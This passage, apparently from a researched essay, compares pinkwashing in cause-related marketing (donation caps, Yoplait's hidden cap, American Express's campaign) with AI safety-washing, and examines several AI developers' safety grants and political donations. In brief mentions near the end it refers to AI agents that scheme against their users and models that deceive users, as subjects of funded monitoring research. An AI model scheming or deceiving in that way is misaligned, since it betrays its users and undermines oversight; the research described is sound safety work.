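# Pinkwashing and AI safety-washing: can donation caps and fine print show when a safety campaign outweighs safety spending?

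## Pinkwashing and safety-washing: where the terms come from

Critics use "pinkwashing" to accuse companies that sell goods under the pink breast cancer ribbon of giving little to the cause or of selling products linked to the disease. "Safety-washing" is a newer term, applied mostly to AI developers, the companies that train and sell advanced general-purpose AI models. It means presenting a developer or its work as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. Both words are modelled on "greenwashing", the older term for misleading environmental claims.

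Campaigners against pinkwashing developed a short set of checks that shoppers can run on a pink product, mostly by reading the label and the fine print. It is an open question whether the same checks could identify an AI developer whose safety campaign costs more than its safety spending. A safety campaign here means a developer's paid and organised public communication about its commitment to safety, and safety spending means the money, staff and computing power it uses to find or reduce the risks of AI systems.

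### The American Express campaign

Pink ribbon goods are a form of cause-related marketing. Kerr and Das quote a 1988 definition by the marketing scholars Varadarajan and Menon, in which a firm offers a specified amount to a designated cause when customers make purchases that bring the firm revenue. A tie-in is a promise of this kind, where each purchase or other customer action triggers a stated gift.

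The first modern national charity tie-in dates from 1983, when American Express promised the restoration of the Statue of Liberty one cent for each use of its card and one dollar for each new card. Jerry Welsh, then the company's head of worldwide marketing, had already tried the idea in single cities with local causes. In *An Interview with Cause-Related Marketing Pioneer Jerry Welsh* (2009), he recalled thinking of a national version in his office while looking at the Statue under restoration.

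*Pink Profiteers* (Horne, 2013), a law review article on misleading charity promotions, puts the advertising budget at $6 million and the sum raised at over $1 million. It reports that card use rose 28 percent and card applications 17 percent. Welsh gave the donation as $1.75 million and agreed that it was "essentially correct" that applications rose 45 percent and that card use rose 28 percent in the first month. Neither source explains the large gap on applications, but their donation figures are compatible. Using Horne's figure for the advertising and Welsh's for the donation, American Express spent about $3.40 on advertising for every dollar it gave.

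So the campaign that gave cause-related marketing its name would fail a test that only compared the cost of the advertising with the size of the gift. But Welsh said that the publicity and advertising raised perhaps ten times as much for the restoration as the company itself donated. If he was right, a $6 million campaign brought the Statue something like $17 million from other people. Welsh had every reason to think well of his own work, but it is plausible that advertising about a cause brings in donations from others, and a test that compares only advertising and the company's gift leaves those donations out.

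Welsh also told his interviewer that cause-related marketing "is not philanthropy", and that if it were, he would have called it something like "Marketing-Related Philanthropy". The ads presented the campaign more delicately. Jeff Atlas, who led the creative work, explained in *Jeff Atlas Remembers Amex's Statue of Liberty Campaign* (2009) that he chose a dignified tone because a jokier one would have made people think the company was using the Statue to make money. His headline gave customers an "unabashedly sentimental" reason to use the card.

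Other companies quickly adopted the method. According to Horne, corporate spending on it grew from almost nothing in 1983 to $922 million in 2003.

### How the pink ribbon became a sales device

The first breast cancer ribbons were peach, and Charlotte Haley made them to protest how little public money went to prevention. Haley, a 68-year-old whose grandmother, sister and daughter had all had the disease, made the loops by hand in her dining room and gave them out in sets of five. Each set came with a card saying that only 5 percent of the National Cancer Institute's $1.8 billion budget went to prevention and urging people to wear the ribbon to wake up their legislators. According to *Pretty in Pink*, a 1998 magazine article by Fernandez, Alexandra Penney, the editor of the women's magazine *Self*, wanted a ribbon for her 1992 breast cancer issue, and Evelyn Lauder of the cosmetics company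 Estée Lauder had promised to put it on counters across the country. They asked Haley to join them, but she refused, saying they were too commercial, and *Self*'s lawyers advised using another colour.

That autumn Estée Lauder handed out 1.5 million pink ribbons at its counters, each with a card explaining how to do a breast self-exam. The ribbon no longer carried Haley's demand about prevention, though the company also collected more than 200,000 petitions asking the White House for more research money. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a large breast cancer charity, had given pink ribbons to runners in its New York race the year before.

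Marketing campaigns followed within a year. Carol Cone, a public relations consultant, had research showing that more than half of consumers would switch to a brand associated with a good cause if cost and quality were the same. In 1993 she helped the cosmetics company Avon build a campaign around a $2 ribbon pin, which raised $10 million in its first two years. By 1998 Cone counted 80 to 100 companies in the field, excluding small ones. She told Fernandez that they were interested because breast cancer is "safe". Unlike AIDS, it raised no awkward questions about how people lived.

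Sales of some of these products did not fund any donation. New Balance gave money from its Race for the Cure caps and socks, but a Komen spokesperson described the company's pink ribbon sneakers as "just for awareness". Their ribbon was a faint outline on the tongue, which hardly anyone but the owner could see. Not everyone in the movement objected to companies selling pink ribbon products. Beverly Baker, whose organisation for lesbians with cancer received ribbon money, said Avon had put money back into the cause and that she would not take issue with that.

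### What Breast Cancer Action told buyers to ask

Members of Breast Cancer Action, a campaigning group in San Francisco, kept asking where the money went. In the podcast *The Think Before You Pink Project* (2019), Karuna Jaggar, then the group's executive director, called the result a "follow-the-money project" that left people dissatisfied, because companies were earning a lot in the name of awareness and passing on pennies on the dollar at best. In 2002 the group launched a campaign called Think Before You Pink with an advertisement in *The New York Times* headlined "Who's really cleaning up here?" According to the website PostKiwi, the campaign criticised Eureka, Avon, Yoplait and American Express, which had run its Statue of Liberty campaign nineteen years earlier.

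The heart of the campaign was a list of questions for shoppers. In Breast Cancer Action's *Think Before You Buy Pink* (2026) there are four:

- Does any money from the purchase go to breast cancer programmes, and how much?
- Which organisation gets it, and what will that organisation do with it?
- Is there a donation cap, meaning a most that the company will give however much it sells, and has the company already reached it?
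- Does the product expose people to substances linked to breast cancer, and what is the company doing about that?

The question about the amount can reveal how a gift is structured as well as how small it is. A company that puts a ribbon on the box may be making a flat gift, a fixed sum that does not depend on sales. The shoe company Dansko set its 2010 donation at $25,000 whether or not anyone bought its pink ribbon clogs. When the gift does depend on sales, it may still be small. Pink Ribbon Blues' *Before You Buy Pink* (2010) gives the example of a $14.95 DVD that sent 50 cents to Komen, a little over 3 percent of the price. The same page describes pink tennis balls whose packaging promised 15 cents to "a Breast Cancer Research Organization" without naming one. The best-known cap is Yoplait's from 1999, which limited the company's gift to $100,000 after customers had been led to expect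 far more. A guaranteed minimum is the least a company will give however little it sells, and until sales-based gifts exceed it, another purchase adds nothing.

The last question is whether the company's conduct fits what it says it cares about, which can't be answered from amounts of money.

An earlier version of the list, which PostKiwi reproduces, also asked, "How much money was spent marketing the product?" This is the closest parallel in the pink ribbon campaign to comparing an AI developer's safety campaign with its safety spending. The 2010 and current lists omit the question, probably because a shopper can find a donation cap on a label, if the company printed it, but no label gives the advertising budget.

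In 2019 Jaggar still said that companies "all too often" spend much more on promoting a donation than on the donation itself. Her example was Baker Hughes, an oil services company that gave Komen $100,000 and shipped pink drill bits around the world with mammography brochures in the containers. She said the promotional material cost far more than the gift, but gave no figure. Breastcancer.org's guide *What Is Breast Cancer Pinkwashing?* is more cautious, saying there "may even be" companies that spend more on the campaign than they donate. Outsiders have seldom had the numbers to prove the claim, though it is easy to believe, especially after the American Express case.

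Breast Cancer Action stopped work in December 2024, according to Our Bodies Ourselves (2025), a women's health organisation that took over part of its material. Breast Cancer Action (2025) reports that it passed Think Before You Pink to Breast Cancer Prevention Partners.

### Small gifts, harmful products and the practice itself

Breast Cancer Action coined "pinkwashing" in 2002 with a narrower meaning than most people now give it. By the group's definition, a pinkwasher claims to care about breast cancer by promoting a pink ribbon product while making or selling products linked to the disease. Jaggar insisted in 2019 that a pink ribbon promotion was not pinkwashing without this hypocrisy.

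Common usage has drifted toward money. Healio's *Addressing 'pinkwashing'* (2023), a blog post on a medical news site, leads with the sense of using the ribbon to sell things "without a meaningful donation", and adds harmful products afterwards. The complaint about small gifts is still very much alive. Legault (2026), in *Breast Cancer Awareness Month Shouldn't Turn Survivors Into a Sales Pitch*, wrote as the mother of a woman diagnosed at 27 that buyers think they are paying for research or patient support when too often they are adding to a company's profits. She also conceded that the marketers are not exactly lying, since a person in a breast cancer T-shirt does raise awareness. (The word has a separate life in which it refers to companies that use rainbow branding to feign support for LGBTQ+ people. That sense plays no part here.)

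The two meanings are worth separating because they call for different evidence. Accounts and wording can show whether a company gives little, but judging harm requires evidence about what the product does, and the science may be in dispute. A generous donor might sell something carcinogenic, while the maker of a harmless T-shirt might give nothing.

Horne also distinguishes objections to the "essence" of cause-related marketing from objections to its "form". People who object to the essence think the practice does harm even when every figure is on the label. They say it favours causes that are easy to sell, exploits suffering for profit, and gives companies influence over the cause. Horne gives the example of Avon, which offered to fund a breast cancer group that studied environmental causes of the disease, on condition that the group not criticise Avon. People who object to the form accept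 the practice but want better information, such as the amount, the recipient and any cap.

Horne sides with the second camp on the law. She argues that many charities want these partnerships and a ban would take the choice from them, so lawmakers should deal with deception and leave the rest to activists. There is a case for keeping the partnerships. Komen raised $35 million from its corporate partnerships in 2005, and its founder, Nancy Brinker, thought that refusing to use consumerism against social ills made no sense in a country built on it. But Horne's solution doesn't answer the deeper objection, because printing the size of the donation on the carton doesn't stop a company from steering research away from its own products.

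The cost of the advertising seems relevant to both kinds of objection. Breast Cancer Action used the comparison between advertising costs and donations as a reason to skip the product and give directly to a charity. Someone who objects only to the form could ask for the same figure to be disclosed and let buyers judge it for themselves.

### Safety-washing

The post that popularised the AI version of the term, *Safetywashing*, appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. According to the post, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it. The author argues that as AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) attracts more money and attention, more people will have reason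 to present their projects as more helpful to alignment than they are. The author calls this "safetywashing" because a name makes the behaviour easier to notice.

The butterfly story makes the same complaint about promotion costs as critics of pink ribbon campaigns do. Its evidence is thin, as the author acknowledged. The figures seemed to come from a book hostile to the company, and the author admitted in a footnote that it would be no great surprise if they were misleading. The author had confirmed only that the preserve and the advertisements exist and that the numbers were not absurd. The post's one AI example is different. A start-up that wanted to train models to operate every software interface in the world called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author doubted that description, but nobody compared what the company spent on making the claim with what it spent on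 safety. The term was therefore introduced to AI with a story that compared two budgets, but people have mostly used it in a looser sense.

Nor was the word quite new. A commenter on the post remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

In January 2023, a second, detailed post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author had drafted it before noticing the first.

That author defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. According to the post, a company can pick whichever approach to safety suits it, or use "safety" for other virtues the public wants, such as a model that avoids hateful language. It can also set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. The author worried partly that a company that gets credit for safety from a label has less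 reason to pay for the work.

One reader replied that the parallel with greenwashing is flawed in an important way, because outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how a farm treats its animals, but nobody agrees on what good AI safety work is. The reader thought that making a model less biased was safety work, and feared that the term "safety-washing" would be used to attack anyone with a different view of the problem. The author agreed with much of this but doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as settled as the reader implied.

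The reply is a strong argument against grading the quality of a developer's research. It is weaker against comparing costs, since money and staff can be counted even when people disagree about their merit. Breast cancer campaigners could similarly add up a company's donations while disagreeing about whether mammography or research into environmental causes deserved the money. But the reply does show that a total for safety spending means little until someone states what counts as safety, and that a generous or strict definition could change the verdict.

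Legum (2026) makes a recent version of the accusation in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, which discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Legum described Amodei's proposals as "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive indication that Anthropic was reining in its own development. This charge concerns conduct, similar to Breast Cancer Action's last question, and tallying budgets would not settle it.

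Someone judging a case like this would do best to start with the wording of the promise. It may resemble a tie-in, or it may be a resource pledge, which is a promise to give a stated share of money, staff or compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models) to safety. The next step is to look for a limit, such as a cap, an end date, or a definition that lets ordinary product work count. The judge can then estimate the safety spending and the cost of the campaign over the same period and decide what the result means, including whether the developer is also making the hazard it warns about. Many of the figures will be missing unless the developer publishes them voluntarily or a disclosure rule requires it to.

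## How a charity tie-in can promise more than it gives

A tie-in has an amount per purchase, and it may also have a guaranteed minimum and a donation cap. To work out the gift, multiply the amount by the number of purchases. If the result is below the minimum, the company gives the minimum, and if it is above the cap, the company gives only the cap. With *a* for the amount per purchase, *n* for the number of purchases, *M* for the minimum and *C* for the cap:

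gift = min(*C*, max(*M*, *a* × *n*))

If there is no minimum, *M* is zero. If there is no cap either, the gift is just *a* × *n*.

Another purchase increases the gift only while *n* is between *M* ÷ *a* and *C* ÷ *a*. Below that range, the company owes the minimum anyway, and once *n* reaches the upper limit, the company stops giving.

Yoplait, a yogurt brand owned by General Mills, ran a campaign with both limits in 2010. It promised Komen 10 cents for every pink lid customers sent in, up to $1.6 million, with a guaranteed minimum of $500,000. So the first 5 million lids added nothing to the guaranteed amount, each of the next 11 million added 10 cents, and any after that added nothing. Yoplait's Catherine Cox Draper told Perishable News (2010) that people had proven over the years that "every lid really matters". Under the 2010 terms, that would be true only if the total ended up between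 5 and 16 million lids.

Horne objects to undisclosed minimums as well as undisclosed caps, since in both cases buyers may think their purchases add to a donation when they don't. But a minimum guarantees the charity some money even if the campaign flops, while a cap limits what it can gain if the campaign does well.

It also matters what *n* counts. A pink Yoplait carton raised money only if the customer sent back the lid, and many people presumably threw theirs away. KFC's 2010 campaign for Komen gave 50 cents for each bucket that restaurant operators ordered, according to *Overestimation of Donation Amount in Cause-Related Marketing* (Atere, 2020). Customers' purchases therefore affected the donation only indirectly.

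### Yoplait's 1999 campaign

In 1999 Yoplait promised 50 cents to breast cancer research for each lid that customers returned. They returned 9.4 million lids, which would have meant a donation of $4.7 million. But General Mills had decided beforehand to give no more than $100,000, and it had not told its customers. The first 200,000 lids reached that cap, and the other 9.2 million added nothing. The company gave about 2 percent of the implied sum, or about one cent a lid.

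Horne imagines a shopper who buys ten cartons and believes she has sent $5 to research. But on average, ten returned lids raised about 11 cents.

In Horne's account, the customers who sent in the first 200,000 lids each gained the charity the full 50 cents per lid, and only those who came later were unlucky. This seems too generous to the campaign, because so many lids came in that no single customer's lid changed the total. If one of the early customers had thrown her lid away, a later lid would have taken its place, and General Mills would still have given $100,000.

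Georgia's secretary of state, Cathy Cox, investigated and concluded that Yoplait's failure to disclose the cap was deceptive. In December 1999 General Mills agreed to give another $63,000. Georgia based the sum on its share of the $4.7 million that Yoplait would have donated without a cap. The state's shoppers accounted for 1.32 percent of Yoplait's national sales during the campaign, which made Georgia's share about $62,000.

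But Georgia could act only for its own consumers. If every state had got the same terms, the company would have had to pay roughly the full $4.7 million. Instead, the settlement brought the total to $163,000, only about 3.5 percent of the amount promised on the lids.

Yoplait's donation terms changed quickly. Chief Marketer's *Best Long-Term Campaign* reports that in 2000 the brand pledged $550,000 upfront, more than five times the previous year's cap, plus 10 cents for every lid. By September 2001 Yoplait had a stated cap of $500,000 (Holmes, 2001). Caps in later years were higher (for the 2012 terms, see Engage for Good's *Campaign*, 2012).

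| Year | Gift per lid | Cap | Lids needed to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 50 cents | $100,000 (undisclosed) | 200,000 |
| 2001 | 10 cents | $500,000 | 5 million |
| 2010 | 10 cents | $1.6 million | 16 million |
| 2012 | 10 cents | $2.5 million, including $500,000 already given | 20 million |

The 1999 offer had the highest amount per lid but was by far the worst of the four for the charity. If customers had sent in 9.4 million lids under the 2001 terms, Komen would have received $500,000. Yoplait was expanding its work with Komen anyway, and in 2000 it signed a three-year deal as the main sponsor of the charity's Race for the Cure, so Georgia may not have caused the improvement, even though the timing fits.

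Even when a company discloses a cap on its donation, buyers also need to know how close it is to reaching that cap. Breast Cancer Action's *Pinkwashing* describes a line of pink ribbon shoes and clothes that Reebok sold in 2010 for between $50 and $100. Reebok limited its gift to $750,000 and had no way to alert customers when it reached that limit. A customer who read the limit on the label could tell that her purchase might add nothing to the gift, but she couldn't tell whether Reebok had already reached the limit.

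### "A portion of the proceeds"

Many companies don't state how much they donate per purchase. Breast Cancer Action gives the example of a music box whose maker said that "a portion of the proceeds" would help fight breast cancer, which gives buyers no amount to use in the formula.

The marketing researchers Pracejus, Olsen and Brown (2003) sorted internet offers that promised a charity donation by whether a reader could work out the amount. They classed "a portion of the proceeds" as vague, a percentage of profit as estimable, because a reader could guess the profit, and a percentage of the price as calculable. Horne reports that 70 percent of the offers were vague, and Atere reports that vague and estimable offers together made up close to 96 percent. A buyer could therefore calculate the donation from the advertisement in only about one offer in 25.

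The researchers also asked people how much they thought "a portion" would be. For a product costing $49.98, the answers ranged from nothing to $25, and for one costing $499.98, from nothing to $300. So the most optimistic readers expected at least half the price to go to charity. These extremes don't show how far off a typical reader was. But the study found that the donation people expected affected whether they chose the charity product over a similar one without a donation, so misreading "a portion" could change what people buy.

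"Ten percent of the profit" sounds much more exact. *When Profit Equals Price* (2003), a second paper by the same three researchers, tested this kind of wording and found that people generally overestimated the gift, including people with formal accounting training. Estimates were more accurate when the offer gave a dollar amount, such as one dollar from each five-dollar purchase.

Atere sets out the paper's two explanations. Some people skip estimating the profit and take the percentage of the price. Others estimate the profit but guess much too high. Suppose a company makes 50 cents on a $5 product and gives 10 percent of its profit. The gift is 5 cents, as advertised, but a reader who confuses profit with price will expect 50 cents, and one who thinks the company makes $2 will expect 20 cents.

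Atere also tested whether people overestimate the donation more when a company supports several charities at once, and found no significant effect. The overestimates seem to come from the wording, though one null result is weak evidence for this.

### How buyers respond to caps and minimums

Buyers dislike donation caps, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet about them. Michael Tsiros and Caglar Irmak, marketing researchers at the University of Miami, published the main study of this in 2020. According to Boston College's *Framing the donation*, they surveyed 1,820 people in four purchase settings, some simulated and some real. They compared promises to give "at least" a certain sum with promises to give "up to" one, and tested both high and low sums.

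When a company promised to donate "at least" a certain sum, people were more willing to buy if the sum was low. For example, a company would do better with a guaranteed minimum of $100,000 than with one of $10 million. With "up to", the higher sum did better.

People probably prefer a company to guarantee less because they want their own purchase to count. A company soon passes a low minimum, and each sale after that adds to the gift. A high minimum may be so far off that one more sale makes no difference, and a low cap may already have been reached. Tsiros gives a similar explanation in Heisler's *Charitable Campaigns with High Dollar Goals Are Causes for Concern*, saying that if the goal is too high, people assume their contribution won't mean much.

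The study also found that "up to" wording lowered people's opinion of the company, because its generosity appeared to end at the maximum. Tsiros called this "demotivating", especially for people who already cared about the cause. So a company that honestly prints its cap looks worse than a rival that has one and doesn't mention it. It can reduce this disadvantage by setting the cap high, which also helps the charity.

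Buyers don't always look so closely at the numbers. INFORMS's *When firms and customers share charitable responsibility profits rise but donations fall* (2017) describes a study of "pay what you want" sales, where the firm promised a percentage of its revenue to charity and customers chose their own price. Customers responded to whether the firm gave, but very little to how much, so a firm could get most of the benefit from a tiny gift.

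The 2017 result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Pracejus and his colleagues that the expected donation affects what people choose. The settings differ, and people who set their own price may be thinking mostly about looking fair. But if the 2017 result holds more widely, clearer labels would do less than campaigners hope, because many buyers would see how small the donation is and buy the product anyway.

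### Advertising costs and sums raised

A cap makes it easier to compare a company's advertising spending with its gift. The advertising budget and the number of sales are usually secret, but the cap is the most the company can give. If the advertising cost more than the cap, it cost more than the gift, however many people bought the product.

Yoplait's 1999 campaign is one example. Horne's imaginary shopper, loosely based on the Georgia investigation, remembers a television advertisement in which a famous actress urged viewers to send in their lids. If Yoplait ran anything like this nationally, it very likely spent more on it than the $100,000 cap on its donation. This is an inference from the cap and the usual price of television advertising, so it would not settle a case where the spending and the donation were close, but they probably weren't close here.

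An advertising budget below the cap doesn't show that the company donated more than it spent on advertising, since it may have given much less than the cap.

American Express remains the clearest documented case of a company spending more on the advertising than on the gift, at over three dollars to one. It argued that the publicity drew in other people's donations. (RED) is a brand that companies such as Gap and Apple put on special products, in return for giving a share of the profit to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its organisers defended it differently. Horne quotes a former president of (RED), who called it "punk rock capitalism" and said it lets people who aren't politically active enough to march on Washington make a big corporation "break off a portion of its profit" for a huge social problem.

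On this view the advertising budget was never the charity's money. Gap would have advertised its clothes anyway, and now some of the proceeds go to the Global Fund. This is a fair reply to the charge that the advertising money was taken from people with AIDS. It is a weaker reply to the charge that the company is buying a reputation for generosity at a discount, because that charge is about whether the company looks more generous than it is. The reply also works only if the company would have spent the money on advertising anyway. If a company pays for extra advertisements just to publicise its gift, it could have given that money away.

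The best evidence from ordinary shops suggests that charity tie-ins are less profitable than critics often assume. In *Cause-Related Marketing as Sales Promotion*, Schamp, Heitmann and colleagues (2024) studied 63 campaigns in Germany for everyday products such as food and drink, across 20 product categories. The average campaign ran for 11 weeks, donated 3.2 percent of the product's price and raised weekly sales by 4.9 percent.

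In a rough calculation, a brand that normally sells $100 worth of goods a week would sell $104.90 during the campaign. If it gives 3.2 percent of all sales, it donates about $3.36, more than two-thirds of the extra $4.90 in revenue. The brand still has to make the extra goods and pay for the new packaging and the negotiations with the charity. Unless margins are extraordinarily high, the average campaign would lose money in the short run. A low cap would change the calculation, since the company would keep the extra sales after it stopped giving.

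In the interview *Do Good, Sell More*, Feng and Bhattacharjya (2025) called the average donations modest and the sales gains limited. They said that many brands don't repeat these campaigns, possibly because the returns are too low. Sales gains varied widely between brands. A leading beer brand and a less prominent honey brand gave similar amounts to reforestation, but beer sales rose 14.4 percent while honey sales rose 0.4 percent. The beer was also sold at deep discounts during its campaign, so the donations can't explain the whole increase.

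A small gift does not show that a company made a large profit from the campaign. The company may have hoped for a better reputation in the long run, or it may have misjudged the campaign. Someone who accuses it of profiting from the cause needs evidence of both the profit and the size of the gift.

### Small gifts that add up

Charities that take this money reply that a few cents from each of millions of people adds up. Komen expected its corporate partnerships to bring in $50 million in 2011, up from $35 million in 2005. It said that KFC's buckets alone raised about $4 million, or 50 cents from each of some 8 million buckets. According to Komen, money from partnerships like this one let it provide screening mammograms to 600,000 women in a year.

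Brinker, Komen's founder, described her movement as the "democratization of a disease". Nearly everyone buys groceries, while few people can attend a $200-a-plate fundraising dinner. Horne adds that Komen depended on its partnerships more to spread its message than to raise money. That would be a benefit even where the donation was small, if one agrees with the message.

Yoplait said in 2010 that it had donated more than $25 million to the breast cancer cause. Two years later, Engage for Good put the figure at over $50 million. Lid donations were capped at $1.6 million in 2010 and $2.5 million in 2012, so they can't account for the difference, and the two totals probably count different things. Even the lower total is far more than customers in 1999 had reason to expect from a company that was limiting its gift to $100,000.

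Where the money ends up also matters. Horne cites the Coalition Against Breast Cancer, a charity that took in $9.1 million over five years and spent less than 4 percent of it on research. Much of the rest went to salaries and expenses such as the founders' phone bills. New York's attorney general sued the charity. A company could give such a charity everything it promised and still do almost nothing about breast cancer. Komen, by contrast, required its corporate partners to make certain disclosures and to give significant amounts.

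I think the charities are right that many small gifts can do a lot of good, and that it would be silly to dismiss a 10-cent gift for being small.

But the argument only works while the company is still giving. In 1999, customers' 9.4 million lids should have raised $4.7 million, but the company capped its donation at $100,000.

The amounts are also small next to an ordinary donation. At 10 cents a lid, a customer would have to buy 50 pots of yogurt and send in every lid to match a $5 gift. Even then, those lids would increase the donation only if the campaign's total fell between the minimum and the cap.

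The researchers who studied the German campaigns told Feng and Bhattacharjya that charities should bargain over how long a campaign runs as well as how much it gives per item, because the rise in sales held steady from week to week. This advice is sensible if there is no cap or the cap is high. Under Yoplait's 2010 terms, a longer campaign would have brought Komen nothing more once customers had sent in 16 million lids.

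## Which safety promises by AI developers resemble a charity tie-in

One can check whether a safety promise works like Yoplait's 2010 campaign by asking who pays, who receives the gift, what form it takes, what sets the amount, where the giving stops, and who reports on it. Yoplait paid cash to Komen, customers set the amount by sending in lids, the giving stopped at $1.6 million, and the company announced its own totals.

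The same questions sort five promises by AI developers:

| Promise | Type | Who receives it | What sets the amount | Where it stops | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project, a British research fund | Flat gift | Independent researchers | OpenAI | $7.5 million | OpenAI and the UK government |
| The AI Safety Fund, which four developers and several philanthropists pay for | Pooled flat gifts | Independent researchers | Each donor | Over $10 million in total | The developers' industry body |
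| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | Political donation | An advocacy group | Anthropic | $40 million so far | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing | "Up to" offer of product credits | Organisations that secure software | How much they use the model | $100 million | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts | Matching, in shares | Charities that employees choose | How much employees pledge | One or three shares for each share pledged | Anthropic, in securities filings |

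None of these amounts depends on what customers buy.

### Gifts tied to subscriptions

No AI developer appears to promise a donation to AI safety for each subscription or purchase. The only evidence for this is the lack of any such announcement, so a small or short-lived offer may exist. But a large one would be hard to miss, because a tie-in works as marketing only if customers hear about it.

Tie-ins like this are practical for software. MemoryLane, a small subscription app, promises 5 percent of its net subscription revenue to the Alzheimer Society of Canada and tells customers that a $24.99 monthly plan contributes roughly $15 a year. Austin's *How a rescue dog inspired a $2/month AI* describes an assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude, with half the revenue going to animal rescue. Neither donation goes to AI safety. In *Philanthropy*, Singularity Trading does promise 5 percent of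 its profits to AI safety causes, but it is a trading firm and doesn't develop AI models.

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum is closer to a charity tie-in. In *Jacob Watts's quick takes*, Watts suggested that AI companies add a checkbox to let subscribers direct all the revenue from their subscription to safety research. He thought there was some chance that Anthropic would do it.

The checkbox would have the same weakness as a guaranteed minimum. Suppose a developer already plans to spend $100 million on safety, and subscribers who tick the box bring in $10 million. The developer could count that $10 million toward the planned budget and add only $90 million of its own, leaving total safety spending unchanged. The subscribers' choice would increase safety spending only if their payments exceeded the planned budget or the developer promised to add them on top of it.

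A hidden donation cap misleads buyers only when a company tells them that their purchases change how much it donates. Yoplait's undisclosed cap misled people because the company had told them that each lid added 50 cents. AI developers don't make promises like this, so looking for a hidden cap will reveal little about them. OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project stops at $7.5 million, but ChatGPT subscribers have no reason to think that their payments increase it.

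She may still have chosen a developer because it seemed careful, and she may be wrong about how much it spends on safety. That complaint is about the developer's total safety spending, and finding the cap on a single donation wouldn't settle it. The other questions on Breast Cancer Action's list, about how much money goes to the cause and who gets it, are more useful here.

### OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project

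OpenAI's grant is the simplest of the five promises to check because it is a fixed sum, not a share of an unknown total like the company's 2023 compute pledge. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the grant at about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million.

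The UK government also gives the figure as £5.6 million in its announcement, which Granted AI reposted, and mentions additional support from Microsoft and others.

OpenAI said that its money would not influence which projects the fund chose. The institute already had a selection process and a pool of expert-reviewed proposals, and the grant let it pay for more of them. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications. The £27 million in awards averaged about £450,000 per project, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 of the 60 projects.

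This arrangement avoids conditions like Avon's ban on criticising the company. A researcher with an Alignment Project grant owes nothing directly to OpenAI. A developer can still improve its reputation by announcing the grant, and can do so for little money if readers assume that the grant is typical of everything the developer does.

OpenAI encourages that assumption a little by saying in its announcement that it invests "heavily" in its own alignment and safety research, while giving a figure only for the outside grant. The $7.5 million is solid evidence of a gift to independent researchers, but it isn't an estimate of OpenAI's safety spending, which also includes staff and compute inside the company and could be many times larger.

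### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is older and harder to track. The Decoder reported in 2023 that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were committing more than $10 million to it with philanthropic partners. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The partners include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The headline sum therefore includes philanthropists' money as well as the developers'. If the total was close to $10 million, the four companies gave less than about $2.5 million each on average, though any one of them may have given more. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the donors but not how much each gave.

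The fund made its first grants in 2024. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 more recipients. They were chosen from over 100 proposals and had received more than $5 million in total. Apollo Research, for example, was building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and SecureBio was testing whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

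More than two years after the launch, the fund had paid out at least $5 million in its second round, plus whatever it gave in the first. The December announcement gives no first-round total and no amount for each recipient. It says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects, but not how much remains. Readers therefore can't compare the sum promised with the sum paid, the way Georgia's investigators did for Yoplait, though none of this suggests that money went missing.

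Recipients' accounts help only a little. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists the AI Safety Fund among the nonprofit's main supporters for 2025 but omits the amount the fund gave. FAR.AI raised about three times as much in 2025 as the fund's donors had announced in 2023.

The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed that it did so independently. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then took over. An industry body now manages and reports on a fund that its own members helped pay for. This may work well enough, but it makes a published list of payments more important than before.

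Google and Microsoft are donors to the AI Safety Fund, and Microsoft also supports The Alignment Project, but neither fund's announcements include the amounts. Readers can therefore credit both companies with taking part but can't compare their gifts with OpenAI's. The Forum doesn't name Meta or xAI among the AI Safety Fund's supporters, but that doesn't show whether they give elsewhere or how much they spend on their own safety teams.

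### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its February post, Anthropic (2026) described the group as a new bipartisan 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby. The group wants developers to be more open about how they manage risks, supports export controls on AI chips, and opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

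These are fixed cash sums, like OpenAI's grant, but they pay for advocacy. Safety research produces tools that developers can use on an AI system, such as tests for dangerous abilities or ways to catch a model deceiving its users, whereas successful advocacy produces a law that might require developers to run such tests. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a report on Anthropic's charitable commitments, calls the $40 million "policy spending, not charity".

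A good law may well reduce risk more than any research grant, and that's a reason to record the donation. But counting it as safety spending would require the judge to decide which policies make AI safer, and developers disagree about that. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes political groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that were trying to block state AI rules. Those backers could also say that their preferred policies are good for safety, so if political donations counted, both sides could add them to their totals.

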